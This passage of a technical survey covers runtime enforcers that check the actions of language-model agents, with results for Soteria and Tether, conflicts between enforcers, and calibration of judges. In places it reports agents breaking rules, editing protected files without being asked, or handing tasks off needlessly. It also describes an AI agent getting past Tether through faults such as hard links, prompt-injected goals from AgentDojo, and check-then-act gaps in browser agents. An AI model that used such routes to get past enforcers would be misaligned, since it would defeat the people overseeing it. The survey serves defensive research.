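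Soteria reached 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, while the best result for any alternative was 93%. In each cell of the table, the first number is the safe success rate of the best alternative for that model and benchmark, and the second is Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
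| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the agent without an enforcer was the best alternative or tied for best, so the other enforcers often prevented violations without increasing the number of tasks completed within the rules.

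As with Agent-C, perfect conformance mainly confirms that the software works. He and colleagues also corrected wrong specifications and added missing ones while checking the results. The safe success rates combine the effects of enforcement and planning. The researchers separated these effects on the airline tasks by adding one part of Soteria at a time.

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
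|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Plus sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Plus runtime monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plans made little difference on its own, and only the monitor brought conformance to 100%. With Gemini, the monitor also accounts for most of the gain in safe success. Adding the monitor left the share of tasks completed, with or without violations, at 62%, but the completed tasks no longer broke any rules.

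Planning seems to matter more for the largest gain, which Claude Opus 4.6 made on retail tasks. Without an enforcer, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but in all of them when it had a plan that named the action and its arguments. An unverified plan might have had much the same effect, but He and colleagues didn't test one with Opus.

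The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria's conformance stayed at 100%. Its average safe success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals, so its advantage in completing tasks is uncertain with this model and fewer retries.

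Planning also costs money, since Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without an enforcer. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 without an enforcer to $0.43 with Soteria. But Opus completed 18.6% of these tasks with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without an enforcer if violations are ignored. Without an enforcer, Opus broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

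## Whether the enforcer can itself break the policy

An enforcer that only blocks can miss a violation, but it never executes anything the agent didn't propose. An enforcer that inserts or replaces actions adds steps of its own to the executed trace, and those steps can break rules too. Even if the written policy is right, an enforcer can cause or permit a violation in four ways:

- It inserts or substitutes an action that the policy forbids.
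- Its edit satisfies one policy but breaks another.
- Something changes after the enforcer has checked an action and before the tool runner executes it.
- The enforcer's code differs from the design that somebody proved correct.

### The condition for a safe substitution

Ray gives a condition under which a replacement cannot cause a violation. Let u be the trace executed so far and a′ the replacement for a proposed action a. Ray calls a rewrite prefix-safe if u followed by a′ is good whenever u is good, where a good prefix is, as before, one that contains no irreparable violation. Whether a replacement is safe therefore depends on the history. Under the cap of 100, `pay(Ana, 40)` is safe if Ana has received 60 today, but not if she has received 80.

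Suppose that at each step an enforcer does one of three things. It executes a if u followed by a is good, it executes a′ if u followed by a′ is good, or it executes nothing. A short induction shows that the executed trace is then always good:

- Before the first step, the trace is empty. The empty trace is good as long as the policy allows at least one trace.
- Suppose the trace u is good after n steps. In the next step, the enforcer either adds an action that keeps the trace good or adds nothing, so the trace is still good after n + 1 steps.

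Every prefix of the executed trace is therefore good, which is all that soundness requires for a safety property. This result is useless for the confirmation policy, because even a prefix that ends in an unconfirmed payment counts as good.

The same argument applies to insertions if the enforcer checks the actions one at a time. To insert `auth` before an early `read`, it checks whether the policy allows `auth` after u, and then whether it allows `read` after u followed by `auth`.

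The proof requires the enforcer to record the action it executed rather than the one the agent proposed. Suppose the enforcer replaces `auth` with a request for the user's password but records a login. The next `read` then passes the check, although nobody has logged in.

Doing nothing must also comply with the policy. If waiting can cause a violation, as when a confirmation is due within ten minutes, the enforcer needs the stricter test that shields use.

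### Rechecking the replacement

The induction assumes nothing about where a′ comes from. A fixed rule, a person or a language model can suggest it, provided that the enforcer checks it before execution. An enforcer with an unverified rewriter can therefore work as follows:

1. It checks the proposed action against the executed trace and executes the action if the result is good.
2. Otherwise, it asks the rewriter for a replacement and checks that in the same way.
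3. If the replacement fails the check, or the rewriter has used up its attempts, the enforcer executes nothing and returns an error.

Suppose Ana has received 60 and the agent proposes another 60. The rewriter tries to reduce the payment to fit the cap, but miscalculates and returns `pay(Ana, 50)`. Without the second check, Ana would receive a total of 110, and the enforcer's mistake would have caused the violation. The check rejects the payment, so her total stays at 60. The guarantee also has to come from this check when a trained model rewrites the actions.

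If the rewriter returns several actions, the enforcer should check the whole sequence before it executes any of them. Otherwise it could leave a customer without a flight, as in the airline example.

Human reviewers need the same treatment, because Ray's result covers only reviewers whose decisions always satisfy the condition. If an operator wants a manager to be able to overrule the cap, the policy should include that exception, so that the check accepts payments the manager has approved and still rejects other payments above the cap.

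### Two enforcers and one confidential file

A check against one policy doesn't protect the others. Suppose an operator installs two enforcers, each sound for its own policy:

- The audit policy requires that an email to the auditor follow every read of a confidential file. Its enforcer inserts the email after each such read.
- The secrecy policy forbids any outgoing email after a read of a confidential file. Its enforcer drops such emails.

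The agent proposes `read(salaries)`, where `salaries` is a confidential file. The result depends on which enforcer receives the action first.

| Order | Output of the first enforcer | Executed trace | Broken policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, then secrecy | `read(salaries)`, `email(auditor)` | `read(salaries)` | Audit |
| Secrecy, then audit | `read(salaries)` | `read(salaries)`, `email(auditor)` | Secrecy |

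In both cases, the enforcer next to the tool runner determines what runs, because nothing edits its output. Running the trace through both enforcers again doesn't help, since one would keep inserting the email and the other would keep dropping it.

The joint policy allows a trace only if both policies do. If a trace contains `read(salaries)`, the audit policy requires a later email and the secrecy policy forbids that email, so the trace cannot comply. A trace with no confidential read satisfies both. The joint policy is therefore equivalent to "never read a confidential file", and the enforcer has to refuse the read.

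Checking the policies separately would not reveal this. After `read(salaries)`, the agent can still satisfy the audit policy by sending the email, or the secrecy policy by sending none, but no continuation satisfies both. The enforcer has to combine the policies before working out which prefixes are good. A solver-based check like Agent-C's would reject the read if both rules were in the same formula.

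Combining the policies also changes what kind of enforcer is needed. A gate can enforce the joint policy, which is a safety property. It cannot enforce the audit policy separately, because that policy has the same form as the confirmation policy.

Most operators would presumably rather change a rule than ban the file. They could exempt the auditor's address from the secrecy policy or write the audit record to a local log. Requiring the email immediately before each read would work only once per run, because the secrecy policy would forbid the email needed before the second read.

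Enforcers can also conflict when neither inserts anything. Suppose the enforcer for the login policy receives `auth` and then `read`, and passes both. A second enforcer, which runs after it and forbids logins at night, drops the `auth`. The tool runner then executes only `read`, which breaks the login policy even though the first enforcer has recorded a login.

Enforcers that can only stop the run don't have this problem if their policies are safety properties. Each one outputs a prefix of its input, and if a trace satisfies a safety property, so does every prefix of it. For enforcers that drop individual actions, a single gate is safer. It keeps one record of what it has executed and passes an action only if every policy accepts it.

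### Model-checking enforcers for Android

Conflicts are likely when different people write the enforcers. Riganelli and colleagues designed their Android enforcers so that anyone could add one to an existing library and users could switch each one on or off. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) then examined which of these enforcers could safely run together.

Their main example is Android's media player. One policy requires an app to release the player when its screen closes, and another requires the app to stop a player that it has started. To prevent resource leaks, an edit automaton for each policy inserts the missing call when the screen closes. If `stop` comes before `release`, both policies hold. If `release` comes first, the player no longer accepts `stop`, and the inserted call causes an error that crashes the app.

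Riganelli and colleagues define interference formally. Let Env ‖ F mean the environment Env running together with enforcer F. Suppose F₁ enforces policy P₁ in Env, and F₂ enforces P₂ in Env. The two enforcers interfere if Env ‖ F₁ ‖ F₂ can violate P₁ or P₂, or can reach a deadlock, a state from which it cannot continue.

They search for interference with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The method has four steps:

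1. A translation turns each edit automaton into an input/output automaton, where every inserted action is a separate step. On a real phone, another enforcer may act between two insertions, so the analysis must allow for this.
2. The enforcers are combined into one model that contains every order in which their steps can occur.
3. This model is joined to models of an app's life cycle and of the calls that each resource accepts, plus an environment that generates every possible sequence of events.
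4. The model checker UPPAAL looks for a policy violation or a deadlock.

The life cycle and the resource's rules are the same for every app, so if the models are accurate and the search finds nothing, the enforcers are compatible whatever app the user installs.

The researchers tested 25 policies for ten Android programming interfaces. They found interference in five of the interfaces: the camera, the media codec, the media player, the media recorder and the drawing surface. When they ran the conflicting enforcers on a real device with apps that broke the policies, the app crashed in every case. The analysis can also identify combinations that work. For example, the four camera enforcers cannot all run together, but the ones for camera locking and face detection can.

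Giving one enforcer priority wouldn't resolve every conflict. For example, if a higher-priority enforcer prevents the recording app's enforcer from returning the microphone, the app may fail when it resumes. Two enforcers can also conflict without reacting to the same event, because releasing the media recorder also releases the microphone that another enforcer is tracking.

Developers can fix the media player fault by making `stop` always come before `release`. Reordering can't fix the conflict over the confidential file, because the policies themselves are incompatible. The model checker can find both kinds of fault, but Riganelli and colleagues leave automatic repair to future work. Their analysis also ignores timing, so it wouldn't detect two enforcers that are compatible but slow the phone down badly.

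### When the state changes after the check

The induction assumes that the trace u is still the whole history when the action executes. Suppose two assistants share an account, and each has an enforcer that reads the same running total. Ana has received 40 today. Both assistants propose `pay(Ana, 60)` at the same moment, both enforcers calculate a total of 100, and both payments go through. Ana has then received 160, although each check was correct when it was made.

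Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The usual fix is to make the check and the update indivisible. In this example, an enforcer could add 60 to the shared total before it releases the payment, while a lock keeps the other enforcer from reading the old value. If the payment fails, the enforcer subtracts the 60.

Language-model agents can have long gaps between a check and the action that relies on it, because the model reasons between calls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies cases where an agent reads a resource with one tool and later acts on it with another. GPT-4o labels the pairs of tools that could be vulnerable, and an automaton halts the call and alerts the user when it detects a vulnerable sequence. Another remedy removes the gap by replacing the two calls with a single tool that performs both. This changes the agent's plan, so an enforcer has to check the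 new call like any other rewrite.

According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of this research, these remedies and rewritten prompts together lowered the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The automaton depends on GPT-4o's labels, so it doesn't check for pairs that GPT-4o missed.

On web pages, the gap between the enforcer's check and the agent's action is shorter but harder to close. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that choose a target on a page and then click it. If the page changes in between, the same click can have a different effect. An enforcer might approve a click on "Cancel" that lands on "Pay", even though the agent clicks the exact coordinates the enforcer checked. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to confirm at the moment of the click that the page hasn't changed. The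 paper reports that this flaw is common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

### Tether: checking the effects of a command

Shell commands make the state especially important, because the same text can be harmless at one moment and harmful at the next. *Tether* gives an example with three commands. The first uploads a harmless report, the second copies a confidential inventory over that report, and the third repeats the first. An enforcer should allow the first command and block the third, but it can't tell them apart by their text.

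Tether, built by researchers at Google and two American universities, runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system and records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). It translates these into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows every action the command took, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the copy. A proxy holds each network request until Tether has checked it. Tether therefore approves effects it has observed rather than effects predicted from the command's text.

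Every file has a label, such as public or secret, and a copy gets the same label as the original. In the example, the report becomes sensitive after the second command, so a single rule against uploading sensitive files blocks the third. The rule still works if the agent passes the inventory through several intermediate files.

The part that makes decisions is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. The definition that the theorems describe is the one that runs, so nobody has to translate a proven design into separate code. The researchers proved four properties that hold for any policy in Tether's language:

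- Adding a rule that permits an action never cancels an existing rule's denial.
- If one policy requires another, no rule or exception in the first can bypass the second.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the record of labels and privileges unchanged.

The last property rules out the error with the unexecuted login. The second property makes it safe to combine policies, since an action passes only if every required policy allows it. Tether only allows or denies actions, so one of its policies can't insert an action that another forbids. Tether also can't enforce liveness properties such as the audit policy.

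The researchers also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that if a run starts without secret data in the agent's context, secret data never enters that context. The proofs cover runs of any length. A language model helped to write them, but Lean checks every proof, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right. Lean's role here is like that of the check on an unverified rewriter's output.

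### What Tether still trusts

The theorems concern abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether always derives the right ones from the system calls. If it misses a copy, the new file keeps its old label and a forbidden upload may pass. The researchers therefore tested this part with randomly generated sequences of file operations. For each sequence, they calculated the correct decision and then ran a script that moved the data in a randomly chosen way, such as through a pipeline or a symbolic link. If Tether's decision or the final labels differed from what was expected, that pointed to a bug.

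They also had an AI agent try to get past the enforcer on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed faults such as one in the handling of hard links, which give one file several names. These tests make further faults less likely but can't rule them out. Tether also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's own compiler and runtime working correctly.

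On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that were within its scope. It also blocked something in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked. In another 17, the agent had run a command such as a search through every file on the disk, which Tether treats as reading the secret files. The language-model judge in Claude Code caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

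The perfect score depends on what the researchers counted as in scope. They left out runs with database queries or background processes, which Tether can block but not follow in detail, and attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Of the runs they analysed, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required somebody to understand the content. They also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the false alarm rate may be higher on new tasks.

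The researchers give no figure for Tether's runtime overhead. They say the tracing tool, `strace`, slowed their experiments noticeably, and suggest replacing it with a faster one.

### Proving that two versions of an enforcer agree

Tether has no separate implementation of the part that makes decisions. Many enforcers have both a simple version that is easy to understand and a faster one that runs in production. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, compares two such versions of an enforcer for streamed text, which a language model sends to the user in pieces as it writes. The enforcer must decide on each piece before releasing it, because it can't take back text the user has already seen.

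A rule in this system consists of two text patterns, and the enforcer must withhold the piece that completes the second. The reference version searches the entire text again whenever a piece arrives. The production version stores how far each pattern has matched, so it processes only the new piece. In Frost's example, a rule looks for the whole words "color" and "shape".

| New piece | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Decision |
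|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
| "shape" | Yes, permanently | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The first match is temporary because the next letter turns "color" into "colors". If the production version stored that match as permanent, it would later block "colors shape", which the reference version would release.

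Frost proves by induction over the pieces that the two versions make the same decision each time, up to and including the first block. The theorem covers every rule in a restricted pattern language, every text and every way of dividing it. It shows only that the decisions match those of the reference version. In the last row, for example, both versions withhold "shape", even though the next letter might have turned it into "shapes".

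The proof is a written argument about the algorithm. No proof checker has verified it, and it doesn't cover the Python and TypeScript programs that implement the algorithm. Frost tested the programs on 101,653 cases with the production rules and 100,345 with a public substitute, and found no disagreement. The guarantee still depends on the two languages' runtimes, on the file that contains the rules, and on the application calling the enforcer before it releases each piece. Frost founded the company that sells the system, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when he published the paper.

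The running time depends on the size of the pieces. For a text of 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, the production version took 30.2 milliseconds in total, compared with 96.6 for repeated searches using Python's built-in pattern matcher. With pieces of 512 characters, the repeated searches were faster, at 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the proof and the tests can run the production and reference versions side by side, and the system then blocks the text if they disagree.

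## Errors in the written policy and in the judge

Proofs like Tether's can't show that the formal policy matches what its author meant. If a plain-language rule forbids an action but the formal policy allows it, a sound enforcer executes the action whenever the agent proposes it. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the check finds no violation even though the plan is unsafe.

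### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a user tells an assistant that manages files, "Do not delete a file without my permission." The trace contains `delete(f)` when the assistant deletes file f, and `approve(f)` when the user permits that deletion. A person or a language model then has to turn the sentence into logic. Here are four attempts:

| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | ∀t, f: `delete(f)` at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: `approve(f)` at t′ | Every deletion follows an approval for the same file |
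| B | ∀t, f: `delete(f)` at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t, ∃g: `approve(g)` at t′ | Every deletion follows an approval for some file |
| C | ∀t, f: `delete(f)` at t ⇒ ∃t′: `approve(f)` at t′ | Every deleted file has an approval, before or after the deletion |
| D | ∀t, f: `approve(f)` at t ⇒ ∃t′ > t: `delete(f)` at t′ | Every approval leads to a deletion |

All four are well formed, so a program that checks only the syntax would accept any of them. A few short traces bring out the differences:

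| Trace | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `approve(draft)`, `delete(draft)` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `approve(draft)`, `delete(thesis)` | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `delete(thesis)`, `approve(thesis)` | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| `delete(thesis)` | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| `approve(draft)` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

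Only A agrees with the sentence on all five traces. B looks almost the same, but it lets one approval cover every file, so a user who approves deleting an old draft can lose her thesis too. Even an enforcer for B with a machine-checked proof of soundness and transparency would allow that deletion. D reverses the implication. It permits deletion without approval but makes it a violation to keep an approved file, so an enforcer that can insert actions might add the deletion to comply.

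Even A leaves gaps. If the assistant deletes the draft and later creates a new file with the same name, the old approval covers the new file. The user cannot withdraw permission. The assistant can also erase a file's contents without asking, unless the enforcer counts overwriting a file with nothing as `delete`.

Errors that forbid too much tend to be noticed quickly, because the agent fails at ordinary tasks and somebody complains. An error that permits too much, such as B, can go unnoticed until the agent deletes the wrong file. RoboGuard's failures came from faulty constraints that permitted too much.

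### How often language models mistranslate

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the field's bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL is a standard input language for automated planners. Its domain files list the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and its problem files give the starting state and the goal.

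The range of 24.8% to 34.2% consists of two results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Models were given a domain file and a description of a problem about stacking blocks, carrying balls or painting floor tiles, and had to write the problem file. Of the files written by GPT-4o, a general model, 96.1% were readable, 94.4% had a solution, and 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

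A generated file can use different names or omit a redundant fact and still pass the comparison with the correct answer. A program turns the generated file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts. It adds any facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. If a file has a solution but fails this comparison, it resembles formula B, since a planner will return a valid plan for the wrong problem.

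This is only indirect evidence about safety policies, because the models were translating starting states and goals, not rules. Many errors were also rather superficial. The models kept adding object types to domains that had none, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. Dantas and colleagues report that over 90% of translations of rules into temporal logic are syntactically valid, but that no study has brought the share with the wrong meaning below 10% in open-ended domains.

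GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 60 Planetarium problems to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and let it revise each file up to twice. The final file was equivalent to the reference for 26.7% of the problems, or 41.7% if the prompt included a worked example. On AutoPlanBench, a benchmark with the same three domains, the shares were 84.2% without the example and 71.4% with it. AutoPlanBench uses templates to generate its descriptions from the reference files, whereas Planetarium also uses summaries such as "all blocks are in a single tower". The wording of the input may therefore matter as much as the model.

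Rosa and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and report the same general pattern. The files often passed the automatic checks but agreed with the reference less consistently. So the problem persists in 2026, although the 2024 percentages are a poor estimate of how often current models fail.

Some sentences have no correct translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, and PDDL cannot express 45 of them. A translator that always returns a formula will get all 45 wrong. The researchers deliberately balanced the set, so it doesn't show how common such goals are.

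### Finding and correcting a wrong specification

The most direct remedy is for a person to check the formula against the sentence clause by clause. For the deletion rule, the reviewer would ask what counts as deleting, whose permission is needed, for which file, and when. These questions would reveal the error about the file in formula B and the error about timing in formula C. A reviewer who doesn't read logic can instead say whether each of the five short traces should be allowed.

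Some tools support this kind of review. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, which asks the user about ambiguous requirements, and a method that splits a complex requirement into simpler parts before translating it. They conclude that both reduce errors but don't eliminate them. No one seems to have published figures on how many errors a clause-by-clause review catches. People had checked Soteria's specifications before the tests, but He and colleagues still found some that needed correcting afterwards.

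A language model cannot yet reliably replace the human reviewer. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare each generated file with its description, then checked 24 of the files by hand. The model accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones, so it agreed with the researchers on only 13 of the 24.

#### Deriving the specification from the instruction

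A general policy can't include every restriction that a user might add to a particular request. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, therefore derive a new specification from each instruction. Their example is "Update the schema. Do not delete data without my permission." RefineAct handles it as follows:

1. A language model writes the goal, its parameters and the safety constraints as a single statement in Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax, and the model tries again if there is an error.
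2. A language model breaks the goal into tool calls. Each call has a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which should hold after it. The model also lists risky text patterns, such as `DROP`, the database command for deleting a table.
3. The enforcer intercepts each action the agent proposes. It looks for risky patterns and checks that earlier steps have established the precondition. It can then approve the action, ask the user to confirm it, send it back for revision or reject the task.

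If the agent proposes `DROP TABLE users`, the enforcer blocks the command and explains why. The agent can then use `ALTER TABLE` to change the table without deleting it.

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools. Failures fell from 77% to 39% of tasks, and the average quality of the completed work rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent corrected itself after 68% of blocked actions.

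The improvement is large, but the automatic check in step 1 covers only syntax, so if the model writes the equivalent of formula B, the Prolog interpreter accepts it. The text patterns also only approximate what the user meant. A list containing only `DROP` would miss `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table but keeps its structure. If the match ignores case, the same list would block a harmless command to add a column called `dropoff_time`.

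#### Revising rules from labelled cases

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, start from rules that experts have already written, and revise them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. One rule might block every destructive file command, for example. If people keep labelling the deletion of temporary files as safe, AutoSpec can add an exception:

`destructive_os_inst(e) ∧ ¬is_temp_file(e)`

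The rule now blocks an event e if it is a destructive command and does not target a temporary file.

In each round, AutoSpec collects the traces that the rules classify wrongly. A learning program looks for predicates that separate the missed unsafe traces from the safe traces that the rules flagged. AutoSpec then tries edits based on these predicates, such as adding a condition or an exception, and keeps the best one if it improves the overall score. The result is still a readable rule, so an expert can review it before anyone relies on it.

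Ma and colleagues tested this on 291 traces from coding agents and household robots. They measured the result by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged traces that really are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

AutoSpec's revised rules reached 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots within four or five rounds, with up to 94% fewer false alarms. AutoSpec chooses edits by their score on the labelled traces, so new traces are a harder test. The paper reports that the rules also generalise to unseen cases.

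AutoSpec moves part of the specification problem into the labels and the list of predicates. If reviewers wrongly approve an action, it can learn their mistake. It also can't write a rule about a hazard that none of its 16 to 24 predicates per domain describes. An exception that is right for most users can still be wrong for one of them, such as someone whose only copy of an unsaved document is a temporary file.

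### Misses and false blocks

Some policies depend on a question that no exact test can answer. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. An enforcer can check the recipient against the list, but it needs a judge to assess whether the text contains personal data. The judge gives each email a score s between 0 and 1, and the enforcer blocks the email if s is at least a threshold θ.

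The judge can make two kinds of error, misses and false blocks. The miss rate β is the share of violating actions that the enforcer allows, and the false-block rate α is the share of compliant actions that it blocks.

Suppose a judge gives five violating emails the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35, and five compliant ones the scores 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The two rates then depend on the threshold:

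| Threshold θ | Miss rate β | False-block rate α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, usually called an ROC curve. Ray defines the best possible curve, roc(β), as the lowest false-block rate that any decision rule can achieve with a miss rate of at most β, given the same information. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule ranks actions by how many times more probable the observed information is for a violating action than for a compliant one, and blocks the highest-ranked actions. An enforcer can get below this curve only with additional information.

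A second judge may catch some violations that the first one misses, but it may also block more compliant emails. Suppose two judges each miss 2% of violations and falsely block 5% of compliant emails, and the enforcer blocks an email if either judge objects. Together they miss between 0 and 2% of violations and falsely block between 5% and 10% of compliant emails, depending on how often they err on the same emails.

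Rewriting can also reduce the harm from false blocks. The enforcer could save a suspicious email as a draft for the user to review instead of refusing to send it. If refusing a compliant email does 1 unit of harm and saving it as a draft does 0.25, a false-block rate of 10% causes an average of 0.025 units of harm per compliant email instead of 0.1.

#### Twenty steps with a 2% miss rate

A low miss rate at each step can still lead to a high risk over a whole run. If the agent proposes a violating action at each of H steps, and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

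1 − (1 − β)^H.

For β = 0.02 and H = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. The judge catches 98% of violations but misses at least one in about a third of such runs. Keeping the risk for the whole run at 2% would require a miss rate of about 0.1% per step.

Few agents propose a violation at every step. If each step has an independent 10% chance of being a violation and the judge misses 2% of violations, the risk that it misses at least one over 20 steps is about 4%. The judge's errors may also be correlated. If it misses either every violation in a run or none, the risk over 20 violations is only 2%. With any pattern of errors, the risk over 20 violations cannot exceed 40%, the sum of the individual miss rates.

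### The calibration guarantee

Ray uses a method called conformal risk control to choose a threshold that limits misses. The operator collects n actions known to be violations and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. If the miss rate per step may be at most τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 examples and τ = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

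This works if a new violation is just like the n examples. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, ignoring ties. The enforcer misses the violation only if its score lands in one of the lowest k positions. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most τ.

For a run of H steps, Ray divides the permitted risk δ equally among the steps, so the miss rate per step may be at most τ = δ/H. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, τ is 0.25%. With 99 examples, (n + 1)τ is then only 0.25, which rounds down to zero. There is no zeroth-lowest score to use as the threshold, so the method sets the threshold low enough to block everything, which preserves the guarantee but prevents the agent from doing any work.

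The operator would need at least 399 violating examples to get a usable threshold here. The operator could instead calibrate on whole runs, which removes the division by 20, so 19 runs would be enough. Those runs would have to be representative of future runs as a whole, not just contain similar violations. Even with enough examples, the guarantee doesn't limit the false-block rate. If violating and compliant actions get similar scores, a threshold that catches nearly all violations also blocks most legitimate work.

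The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping collected violations with future ones would not change any probabilities. A new tool or a new version of the agent's model may break this assumption. The labels also have to be correct. The guaranteed risk is an average over possible sets of examples, so an operator who collects an unrepresentative set may get a worse enforcer.

An attacker who can alter the text the judge reads also breaks the assumption. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the limit on the risk for a whole run of H steps grows from δ to δ + Hη. For example, if η is one percentage point, the limit rises by 20 points over 20 steps. In Ray's tests, altered input raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges.

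### The test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. The 97 ordinary user requests counted as compliant, and the 35 goals that an attacker tries to plant in the agent's input counted as violations. The judges included open-weight models, closed models and models built as guards.

A judge's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 23 judges had AUCs from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no judge clearly better than Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open-weight model with an AUC of 0.81.

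He then calibrated each judge on half of the data and tested it on the other half, treating each instruction as a single step. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because the formula needs at least 19 violations to give a usable threshold and half of the 35 violations is at most 18. With a permitted rate of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the compliant requests. At 20%, it missed about 14% of violations, but the statistical uncertainty was too large to confirm that the true rate was below 20%.

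Calibration caused far fewer false blocks on an easier set of 60 tool calls. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, a 7-billion-parameter judge with an AUC of 0.98 missed about 6% of violations and falsely blocked 3% of compliant calls, while a 3-billion-parameter model falsely blocked 58%. A judge that does well on one kind of violation may do worse on another. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, caught 85% of the violations in this set but only 54% of the attacker goals from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%.

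The AgentDojo results probably understate what a judge could do with more context. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own and count as violations only because they didn't come from the user. The judges received the instruction but not its source, so even a much better model would have had to guess in those cases.

Ray found that knowing the source of an instruction greatly helped a judge identify unauthorised tool calls, but only if the model was capable of using that information. The test used 123 pairs of identical calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, so a judge that saw only the calls could not do better than 50% at telling which was unauthorised. When the judges also saw the source, the model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, counting ties as half. The model with 3 billion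 scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

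## What happens to the task after an action is blocked or changed

A judge's miss rate and false-block rate describe its decisions on a fixed set of actions, but when an agent is running, a block also changes what the agent proposes next. Recordings of an agent without an enforcer contain no responses to blocks, so they can't show how the agent would behave with an enforcer.

### Two agents that differ only after a block

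Ray proves this with two systems that each take two steps. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't tell violations from compliant actions. With illustrative percentages, the systems look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
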